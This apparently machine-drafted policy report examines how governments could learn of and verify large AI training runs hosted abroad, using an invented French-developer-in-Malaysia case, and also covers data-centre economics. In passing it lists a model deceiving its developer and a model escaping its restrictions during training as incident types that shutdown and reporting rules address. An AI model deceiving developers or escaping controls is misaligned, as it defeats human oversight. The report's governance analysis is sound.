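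The order also required anybody who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second in one data centre, with fast connections between the machines. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the 32,000 in the invented case would not have qualified. A developer could therefore run a reportable training job on a cluster that was below the hardware threshold.

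In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel developers to report. That September, the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent system in which companies would report every quarter on training runs and computing clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted the proposal.

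A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report to the department within 15 days when one of them used the service to train a large model that could help with cyber-attacks. The report would have identified the customer and its source of payment, and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates of the run, and the type of chip.

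This was almost a complete run report, and it came from a party that had no interest in making the run look smaller, but it had gaps. The executive order's interim definition of a large model required both 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so the French company could have avoided a report by doing what it does in the invented case. Whether a data centre abroad was covered might also have depended on which of the American company's legal entities signed the contract.

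The department had not adopted this rule either when Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left in place Trump's January 2021 order on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers.

Both schemes would have sent the information to the US government for its own use, and neither required it to tell an ally or a host state, so other countries lost no guaranteed access. But when the order ended, they lost the best prospect of an American record that they could have asked to see.

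China also concentrates on finished products. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering those services to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of services that have completed a filing. Foreign governments can consult these lists, but they contain little information about training and none about models that companies keep internal.

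### What countries share about models

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a long questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, so every government, including Malaysia's and China's, can read them.

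Participation is voluntary, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. Companies describe their general practice in their own words, and a developer could complete its submission without disclosing that it had a training run under way.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted parties, "including their respective home governments". Like the American proposals, this favors the developer's home country over the country that hosts the computers. The French company would naturally share these details with France, and the commitments do not mention the host country.

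Government institutes that test AI models cooperate more closely. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. In a 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and found out how much the results depended on details such as the language of the test and the model's settings.

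The closest known exchange is between the British and American AI safety institutes. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using access that the companies gave them voluntarily. Both governments therefore held non-public information about the same model at the same time. But the tests took place after the main training was over, and they examined what the model could do, not which data centre had produced it.

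### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that ended in a declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) deals directly with information passing between governments.

News reports give different lists of who signed the Paris declaration, and so do governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and notes that the list is still being updated. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits the Japanese company Sakana AI but includes the other nine companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs,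 Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The additional states probably endorsed the text after Canada drew up its list. Britain's account of the day, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions that the Prime Minister joined the call but not that he signed anything. Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list is unexplained. Libnanews (2026) gives a third count of seven companies, which seems to refer to attendance. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), an account of the French communiqué in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, says that executives from seven companies took part in the meeting.

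Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. The declaration therefore lacks the country that holds most of the world's AI computing capacity, as well as two of the largest companies that both train models and run data centres.

The commitments all concern models. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks.

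The third part of the declaration, on incidents, opens by committing governments, researchers and developers to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the details that follow are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents involving control of AI, and early signs of serious harm. This information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. The signatories will explore whether they need a new mechanism for sharing it.

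Agreeing on a classification is not trivial, because existing rules differ. California counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident only under the conditions described above, and the European code has its own categories and deadlines. If two governments use different definitions, one may wait for a warning that the other sees no reason to send. In 2025, the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, which the signatories could use as a starting point.

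The declaration mentions training mainly in connection with shutdown. Developers commit to having a way to stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use, but they do not commit to telling anyone that training has begun. Another government could still learn about a run through the incident provisions, for instance if a model broke out of its restrictions during training, but it would not learn about runs without incidents this way.

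The French and Dutch governments' versions of the declaration list "verification" among the areas where participants want immediate results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits the word. The declaration does not go on to create inspections or a right to check reports, so the difference has little practical effect for now. However, a government that wanted checks on training runs could cite the French version in support.

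Bahrain, Finland and Norway matter here because they could host large data centres for foreign companies. Their signatures show that hosts are willing to join a declaration about sharing warnings, but not that they are willing to collect or hand over operators' records, since the declaration contains no such request. Governments and developers of frontier models made its specific promises. Microsoft, which is also one of the world's largest operators, did not commit to reporting what its customers do.

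The declaration is also not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but it would not work without regulators to follow it up. According to Libnanews, the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British government plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027 and to work on international standards.

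The lack of sanctions matters less for promises to warn other countries than for most other promises. A government that learns of a spreading cyber-attack often wants its neighbours to know, because it may need their help. Sending a report on an ordinary training run brings no such benefit, and a vague commitment is unlikely to make a government do it.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

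In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China used a more modest name in its statement a day later, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

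The announced AI channel is for incidents, where something has already happened and one side might mistake an accident for an attack. It would not cover a large training run that proceeds normally. Notices of training runs would serve a different purpose, closer to that of a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country agreed to tell the other at least 24 hours before any launch of a strategic ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notices covered routine tests, so that neither side had to guess what a launch meant.

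### How much of this is about runs

The next table lists the main arrangements. Its last column names the parties that may receive the information, which is often a wider group than the group that actually receives it.

| Arrangement | Subject | Who reports | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model, often while the run is under way | Developer | Commission; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
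| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Incident | Developer | Commission and national authorities; foreign regulators as above |
| California, SB 53 | Model, incident | Developer | Public for model reports; state and federal authorities for incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Model, incident | Developer | Public for safety plans; the state for incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Run, model, cluster | Developer; owner of the cluster | US government |
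| US customer checks (proposed 2024) | Run | Operator | US government |
| Hiroshima Process | Company practice | Developer, voluntarily | Public |
| Network of AI institutes | Model | Institutes | Other institutes; public in part |
| Paris call | Model, incident | Governments and developers, voluntarily | Public for evaluations; other signatories for incidents |
| US–China channel | Incident | The two governments | Each other |

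No arrangement still in force requires one government to send another data on a training run in progress. The later discussion of the supplier state's power over chips covers two measures tied to export controls, an American chip rule of November 2026 and a Malaysian disclosure plan.

The existence of the Paris call and the US–China channel, both only weeks old in late 2026, does not show that governments routinely exchange incident reports. Governments have a longer record of exchanging the methods and results of model tests, which is easier because the developer has usually agreed to the test and much of the material is meant for publication.

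The European notice is a partial exception to the general lack of data on training runs. It can reach the Commission during a run, and the Commission acts for 27 countries, several of which host data centres. A developer therefore reports once to a body above the national governments, much as in the proposals for an international register. The Commission can fill this role because the member states had already agreed to a common law and a common enforcer, which countries such as France and Malaysia do not share with each other.

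The missing location is a simpler problem. Of the measures in the table, only the revoked American order expressly required the computers' location to be reported, and only for the largest clusters. In the invented case, the Commission would know the French company's name and training compute, but would have to ask the company where the run was taking place. Malaysia could ask the Commission for the notice if the two had a confidentiality arrangement, but it would need some reason to suspect that the run existed. It might find one in the published list of models, though probably after the French company had retrieved its model and stopped renting the chips.

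## Can anyone check what is reported?

When the French company notifies the European Commission of its run, it supplies the figure for training compute itself. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) examines how a regulator could test such a figure. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but its conclusions are not the Commission's official position. The paper separates the task of checking the compute declared for a run the regulator knows about from the task of establishing that nobody has carried out a large run without declaring it.

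A declared run comes with a company, a model and usually a bill for computing, so officials have figures to compare. They have no such starting point for an undeclared run, so to find one they would have to account for every place that holds enough chips.

### Two estimates of one run

Officials can estimate training compute from the model and its data. For each token of training data, the computers first run the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then work backward to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

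training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only the parameters used for each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters every time, while other models are divided into many sections and use only a few sections for any one token. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a more detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

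The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × top speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their top speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips have to wait for data and for each other's results. The top speed depends on the number format, so the developer has to report that too. A chip is typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

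In the invented case, the French company trains a dense model with 550 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. It uses 32,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The two estimates agree:

6 × 550 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

32,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A reader can roughly check a reported compute figure against the number of chips used and the usual length of a training run. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take.

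Now suppose that the French company wants to stay below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It declares a model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the operator's bill still shows 32,000 H100s for 90 days, the estimate based on hardware is 11 times the reported figure. Both documents could be right only if the chips ran at less than 4% of their top speed, which no company would pay for.

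Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. They cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. If the gap is between two and ten times, officials would have to ask for an explanation. There may be legitimate reasons for it, such as trial runs or inference on the same chips. Developers also often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper might take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

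The comparison is therefore too imprecise to enforce a threshold exactly. If a developer used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared half that, the false report would probably go undetected.

### Who supplies the second figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates. Comparing the two catches mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that understates the size of its model can also understate the size of its cluster. If the French company declared 2,900 chips instead of 32,000, its two figures would match. The researchers accept that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect this kind of fraud.

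The check is much stronger if the hardware figures come from the operator's billing data, even though these give only an upper limit. The operator also knows whether the chips had fast connections to each other, and such connections would suggest a large training run. But the operator's information adds little if the operator and the developer belong to the same company.

The Commission's main difficulty is legal. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would have to enforce European law abroad or rely on other governments. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in the meantime, in which developers ask their operators to confirm the figures. Honest developers would have some reason to take part, but those that had lied would decline.

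Electricity records provide another check on a declared run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 32,000 H100s would use about 97 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, while 2,900 would use about 9. Anyone with the grid company's records could easily detect a lie of that size, as long as little else was running in the building.

Officials can also test the finished model. Performance tends to improve with training compute, so a model that does far better than expected from its declared compute is worth investigating. Testing requires no help from the host country, but it can cast suspicion on a developer that has found a more efficient method. Officials also need access to the model, which they often won't have if the company doesn't release it.

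A more thorough method is to repeat parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. An inspector then repeats a few short stretches of training, starting from one saved copy and checking whether the result matches the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes this as a way to confirm practically every property of a run. (Scher also worked on the treaty proposal discussed earlier.) But the inspector needs the developer's most valuable secrets, so this would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. No such data centre exists yet for rival governments.

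### Searching for undeclared runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared runs into two parts. Officials must account for what known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

The operator of a known data centre can add up the chip-hours it can account for. Suppose a site with 32,000 H100s has 69 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and the operator can prove that 65 million of them went to answering users' questions. The remaining 4 million would yield about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 60% utilisation, which is too little for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten sites with similar remainders would together have enough, so somebody has to add up the remainders across all sites.

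An inventory lists chips by identification number and location, so inspectors can pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. If a tenth of the listed chips had left the building, a random sample of 50 would fail to reveal this only about once in 200 attempts. But sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that were never on it, so inspectors need other sources to find those. Finding a chip in its rack also does not show what it has been computing.

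Sales records help establish what should be on the list. They are relatively easy to collect at the source because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and a handful of companies sell them. But the seller may know only the first buyer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Those chips would still have been listed in the sales records as being in Malaysia.

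Satellite images can show a large building under construction, with its power supply and cooling equipment. Infrared images can show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, as a busy data centre does. Neither kind of image is likely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and some factories look similar. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a government could hide a site with 5,000. A training run can also be split across several data centres, as Google did with its early Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards and treating the search for secret buildings as a backup. Baker and colleagues also regard satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

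*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s depended on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies to check compliance. A missile silo is easier to recognise from above than the contents of a computer hall, so on-site inspection matters more for AI. The paper proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks, so that inspectors learn as little as possible about the companies' work.

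The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose goes further, with continuous checks inside every declared site. If inspectors could not be sure enough of what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is off, but shutting chips down would be very expensive for a data centre with paying customers.

Staff may know more than any of these records show. A run on 32,000 chips involves people at the developer and the operator, and some of them might report a false declaration if they could do so safely. The EU's AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing and interviews among the few methods that governments could use with little preparation, but warn that the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those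 people are.

### The limits of electricity data

Data centres use a lot of electricity, and somebody always keeps a record of it, but officials cannot tell from a reading of 45 megawatts how many chips are in the building.

Even when the type of chip is known, the number of chips estimated from a site's power depends on the other equipment. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, while the invented case assumes 1.4. For 45 megawatts, the first figure gives 37,500 chips and the second about 32,000. The range is much wider if the type of chip is also unknown. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia rates one version of the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rated power in use. Processors, memory, network equipment and cooling add to the total, in proportions that differ between buildings.

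A building that uses a lot of electricity may not contain AI chips. In 2024, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to other kinds of computing. About 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so officials who investigated every large consumer would mostly visit buildings that aren't used for AI. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, a training run that needs 45 megawatts today would need about 28 next year and 18 the year after.

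Inspectors also can't tell from a power reading alone whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. The two often have different patterns of power use, but an operator could disguise a training run at a cost that a government could easily afford. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once while measuring the power draw of the approved work. The inspectors would keep that pattern for comparison and return only if later readings differed from it. The electricity data would then be useful, but only because inspectors had been allowed inside to read the code.

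A low power reading is more informative than a high one. If a site draws only 6 megawatts and has no generators of its own, it cannot be running 32,000 H100s, no matter what anyone declares. Officials can use electricity records to rule out sites too small for a given run and focus on the rest.

### What a landlord knows

The operator discussed so far is a cloud company that owns the chips and rents them out. But in many data centres, the building's owner provides space, power and cooling, and the tenants install their own computers.

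Suppose the American cloud company in the invented case leases its hall from a Malaysian firm. The landlord knows its tenant's name, the electricity bill and who enters the building. It has no commercial need to know how many H100s are in the racks, because it charges for space and power rather than chip-hours. The French company is the tenant's customer, so the landlord's records need not name it. If the French company were reselling the computing, there would be one more company between the landlord and the actual developer.

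If a Malaysian rule required only the landlord to report its customers, the landlord would therefore truthfully name the American company and not mention the French one. To identify the developer, the rule would have to apply to whoever rents out the computers and require that company to ask about resale. The smuggling that the Malaysian minister described shows that a lease is weak evidence that the chips are still there. A landlord whose tenant pays on time may not notice or care that they are gone.

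### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated several dozen methods by feasibility and by the time needed to design and introduce them. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The last column of this table is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | What the host would have to provide |
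|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | A legal duty to register; customs records |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Entry to the building |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Nothing |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Entry, to check the cables |
| Adding up explained chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year | Operators' records |
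| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | High | Under 2 years | Entry and temporary access to code |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years | Little, once the chips are installed |
| Repeating parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years | Access to the developer's files, if the developer refuses |

The least familiar of these methods is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs normally need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but a finished model can answer questions on a small group of chips. An operator that gives each group of 128 chips only a slow link to the rest can show that the site is unsuitable for large training runs without letting anyone read its code. The limits would slow some legitimate work, such as handling images and video, and they may stop working if developers learn to train with less communication between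 chips.

Scher and Thiergart deliberately made the ratings optimistic by assuming that governments around the world want these checks as much as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have little confidence in most of the individual figures. They rate counting chips as highly feasible because people know how to do it, but the rating doesn't cover whether Malaysia would let foreign inspectors do the counting. The table is therefore a better guide to the technical obstacles than to when the checks will happen.

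Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They think monitoring devices on or near the chips could eventually give governments strong assurance, but that a determined state could probably get around them until there is substantial further research. For the next few years, this leaves mostly ordinary methods such as visits, records and interviews, which depend heavily on the host.

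### How far to trust a report

Without Malaysia's help, other governments could read the French company's notice, compare its two estimates and test the model if it is released. The United States could add its sales records and might order the American operator to hand over the bill. A declaration of 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly credible on this evidence, because the company gains little by exaggerating a figure that brings legal duties. A declaration just below a threshold would be much less credible. If no one had declared a large run in Malaysia, that would be almost no evidence that none had taken place.

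Malaysia can send officials into the building without asking another government. Its customs service records chips entering and leaving the country, and the government can require the grid company to hand over detailed power readings. It can also order technicians to answer questions, and protect those who come forward from being dismissed or sued. Foreign governments can get some of this information by spying or through the operator's headquarters, but they cannot easily use it in public or collect it again every few months.

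If all these records agreed with the French company's declaration, other governments could reasonably trust the figure to within a factor of about two. To understate the run tenfold, the company would need a false bill from the operator, and the electricity readings and chip count would still contradict it. Malaysia could also say with some confidence that no undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP had taken place in its large, known data centres. It could say much less about small sites, runs divided between several countries, or later training of existing models.

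All of this assumes that Malaysia's government wants to know. A host government that is protecting the company can delay a visit, warn the operator or pass on a bill it knows is false. Its assurances may then be worse than none, because they discourage others from checking. Other governments would have to insist on sending their own inspectors, or rely on what the supplier state knows about the chips.

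## What does a country gain and lose by hosting AI data centres?

How much Malaysia's government would help other governments depends partly on how much it earns from data centres and how much of that income comes from tenants who prefer to stay anonymous. Hosting brings construction work, some tax revenue and a large buyer for electricity, and it can improve a country's access to chips and its standing with a powerful ally. In return, the country supplies power and water, handles residents' complaints, and becomes more exposed to disputes involving the countries whose companies it hosts.

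### Approved money and spent money

Malaysia's government has approved RM385.7 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026). That is about US$96 billion at four ringgit to the dollar. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* says the country has attracted nearly US$100 billion over the same period, which is so close to the approved total that it almost certainly counts approvals too. A company with an approval may still build later, build less or give up.

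The next table compares plans with money and machines. Its figures come from VietnamPlus, Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026), and AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). AMRO is a regional body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.

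| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment approved since 2021 | RM385.7 billion | VietnamPlus |
| Data-centre investment approved, January to September 2026 | RM123.5 billion | Mustaffa |
| Data-centre construction contracts awarded in 2026 | RM18.2 billion | The Business Times |
| Foreign direct investment in all industries, 2025 | RM66 billion | Pinsent Masons |
| Approved projects | 117, of which 55 operate | The Business Times |
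| Maximum power demand of the 117 projects | 23,500 megawatts | Mustaffa |
| Data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 | 860 to 1,000 megawatts | AMRO |

In nine months, the government approved nearly twice as much data-centre investment as all industries together received from abroad in 2025. The comparison is rough because Malaysian companies and lenders pay for part of the construction. The approved projects could eventually draw more than twenty times the capacity that existed at the end of 2025. Almost half of them are already open, so the open sites must be mostly small or far below their planned size. AMRO expects 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts by 2029.

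Much of the approved money is for projects that are not yet operating. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 projects that a government task force had approved by July was operating. If the RM385.7 billion includes all 27 projects, as seems likely, they make up nearly 60% of it.

HSBC analysts put data-centre investment at nearly 18% of Malaysia's GDP, compared with 1–5% in most economies, according to Entrepreneur's *Malaysia Emerges as AI Hardware Hub with Investments Fuelling Growth* (2026). The 18% is unlikely to be one year's spending, because 18% of Malaysia's roughly RM2 trillion annual GDP is about RM360 billion, close to the total approved since 2021.

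Still, official figures cited by Pinsent Masons show that services grew by 5.9% and construction by 6.5% in the second quarter of 2026, both partly because of data centres.

### What stays in the country

AMRO estimates that Malaysia keeps about 30% of the value added from capital spending on data centres, mostly through construction and materials such as cement, steel and glass. The share is probably lower for AI data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites a Bank of America estimate that chips and other IT equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre. Malaysia imports most of this equipment, though foreign companies assemble some servers there.

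The host country keeps more of the spending once a data centre is running. AMRO estimates that about 70% of operating costs are spent locally, because most of those costs are rent and utilities. Services sold to foreign customers also count as exports. These exports were still modest in 2025, when Malaysia's central bank governor attributed a rise in imports mainly to data centres, as VietnamPlus' *Malaysia invests in data centres to boost exports* reported.

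In the invented case, the French company's 69 million chip-hours would cost $138 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* gives electricity prices of $48 per megawatt-hour for the United States and $90 for Europe. At those prices, the training run's 97 gigawatt-hours would cost between $5 million and $9 million. Malaysia would also receive rent for the building, some wages and any tax on the American operator's profits. Much of the rest would pay for chips that the operator bought from Nvidia.

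Few people work in a finished data centre. AMRO gives an average of 30 to 50 permanent jobs per site, so Malaysia's 55 operating sites would employ 1,650 to 2,750 people. The trade ministry counts 3,693 skilled jobs from data-centre investment since 2021, according to MayCham's *MITI*. The government expects 4,053 jobs from the 27 projects that the task force approved, or about $14 million of investment per job.

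Some forecasts are much higher. *Powering the Digital Future*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates that Malaysia's data centres can create 130,000 to 190,000 permanent jobs by 2030. The jobs it lists include construction work, which ends once a site is built. AMRO agrees that data centres also create indirect work, such as maintenance and repairs, but finds that most of the jobs come before a site opens.

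A host country could gain more from tax than from wages, but countries give up part of that tax to attract data centres. According to AMRO, a new data-centre company in Malaysia can choose a special tax rate of 10% or 15% instead of the ordinary company rate of 24%. On a profit of RM1 billion, the government would then collect RM100 million or RM150 million instead of RM240 million. The company can instead claim an allowance of 60% or 100% of its capital spending, which may be worth more to an operator that buys expensive chips.

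The level of these tax breaks depends on conditions such as the number of local employees, the size of the investment and the use of green technology. None of the conditions AMRO lists concerns the data centres' customers. Malaysia already asks operators for information in return for a tax break, so it could also ask who rents the computers without creating a new procedure.

Data centres in the US state of Virginia generated $600 million in state and local taxes in 2018, according to a local industry association cited in the World Bank's *Compute*. Northern Virginia has the world's highest concentration of data centres. The World Bank warns that tax exemptions can reduce tax revenue and that data centres may crowd out businesses that employ more people. It recommends comparing costs and benefits before offering incentives.

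### Electricity, water and the neighbours

A data centre is most useful to an electricity company that has spare power and nobody else to sell it to. Grimm describes one such company in Norway, Nordkraft, which can offer electricity cheaply because its hydropower plants are in an area with little demand and poor transmission lines. OpenAI is building Stargate Norway there, with a planned capacity of 520 megawatts.

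Malaysia also had spare generating capacity, but demand is catching up. By December 2024, data centres had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. The government now expects them to use about 31% of the country's electricity by 2035. A minister has said the government is considering charging large consumers more to protect households. Operators will also have to pay for power they reserve but do not use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

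Cooling also takes water. AMRO estimates 4.2 million litres a day for every 100 megawatts, so the French company's 45 megawatts would need about 1.9 million litres a day. According to the central bank, a 50-megawatt site can use as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000 (Khaleej Times, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026). Water use varies with the type of cooling. ZDATA, a Chinese company in Johor, told Reuters that its data centre uses only treated wastewater.

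In February 2026, residents of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, held the country's first protest against a data centre, a 300-megawatt complex that ZDATA was building. People living nearby complained of dust, low water pressure and the loss of green hills behind their houses. In CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, one resident said the dust gave his daughter breathing difficulties. He still supported the state's efforts to attract data centres because his children or grandchildren might work in one.

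The Malaysian state of Johor has stopped approving the two categories of data centre that use the most water. Malaysia's federal government has been turning away data centres unrelated to AI. In the state of Selangor, a proposed project was put on hold after residents objected to noise, heat and traffic.

Local complaints about power and water would be the same whoever rented the computers. They therefore push a government to ask operators about power and water, but not about training runs. Power records can still help to check a declared training run, even if officials collected them for another purpose.

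### Chips, influence and dependence

Some host countries want AI chips more than the income from hosting data centres. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a deal between the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The UAE would get Nvidia chips and other American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

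Hosting chips does not give a government control over them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that the host does not automatically control the models trained there. But they think the host has advantages over a country that only rents computing from abroad, because it can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners, and inspect the building. An operator that has spent billions on a site also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

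They compare a group of large hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing would give a host or a bloc real influence if it could credibly threaten to switch the computers off. The comparison probably overstates what Malaysia could do alone. An oil exporter owns its oil, but Malaysia would need new American chips every three to six years to keep its data centres competitive. A developer that rents chips for 90 days can also take its next run elsewhere, so the threat would work much better against the operator than against the French company.

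The United States can use this dependence. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although qualifying American companies are exempt. It has also restricted the sale of large amounts of computing from data centres abroad to Chinese companies. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen" as a result. He gave no data, but his estimate suggests how quickly a supplier's decision can stop projects that a host has approved.

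*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, looks at hosting from the American side. Brookings worries that countries hosting important training clusters could gain leverage over the United States, because moving the clusters would be slow and expensive. Spies or criminals could also steal a model's parameters there, sabotage the equipment or gain covert access to it. The paper introduces a research project funded by Google's charitable arm and does not yet estimate how likely these risks are.

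Another concern is that a host's laws may compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. The host would need the same kind of power to find out about training runs and report them to other governments. An American company may therefore prefer a host that cannot easily demand its records, even if the American government would like to know what other companies are training there.

### The attacks in the Gulf

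On 1 March 2026, during a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Brookings and Reuters both report three sites, and Reuters places two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS confirmed that the strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and that water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

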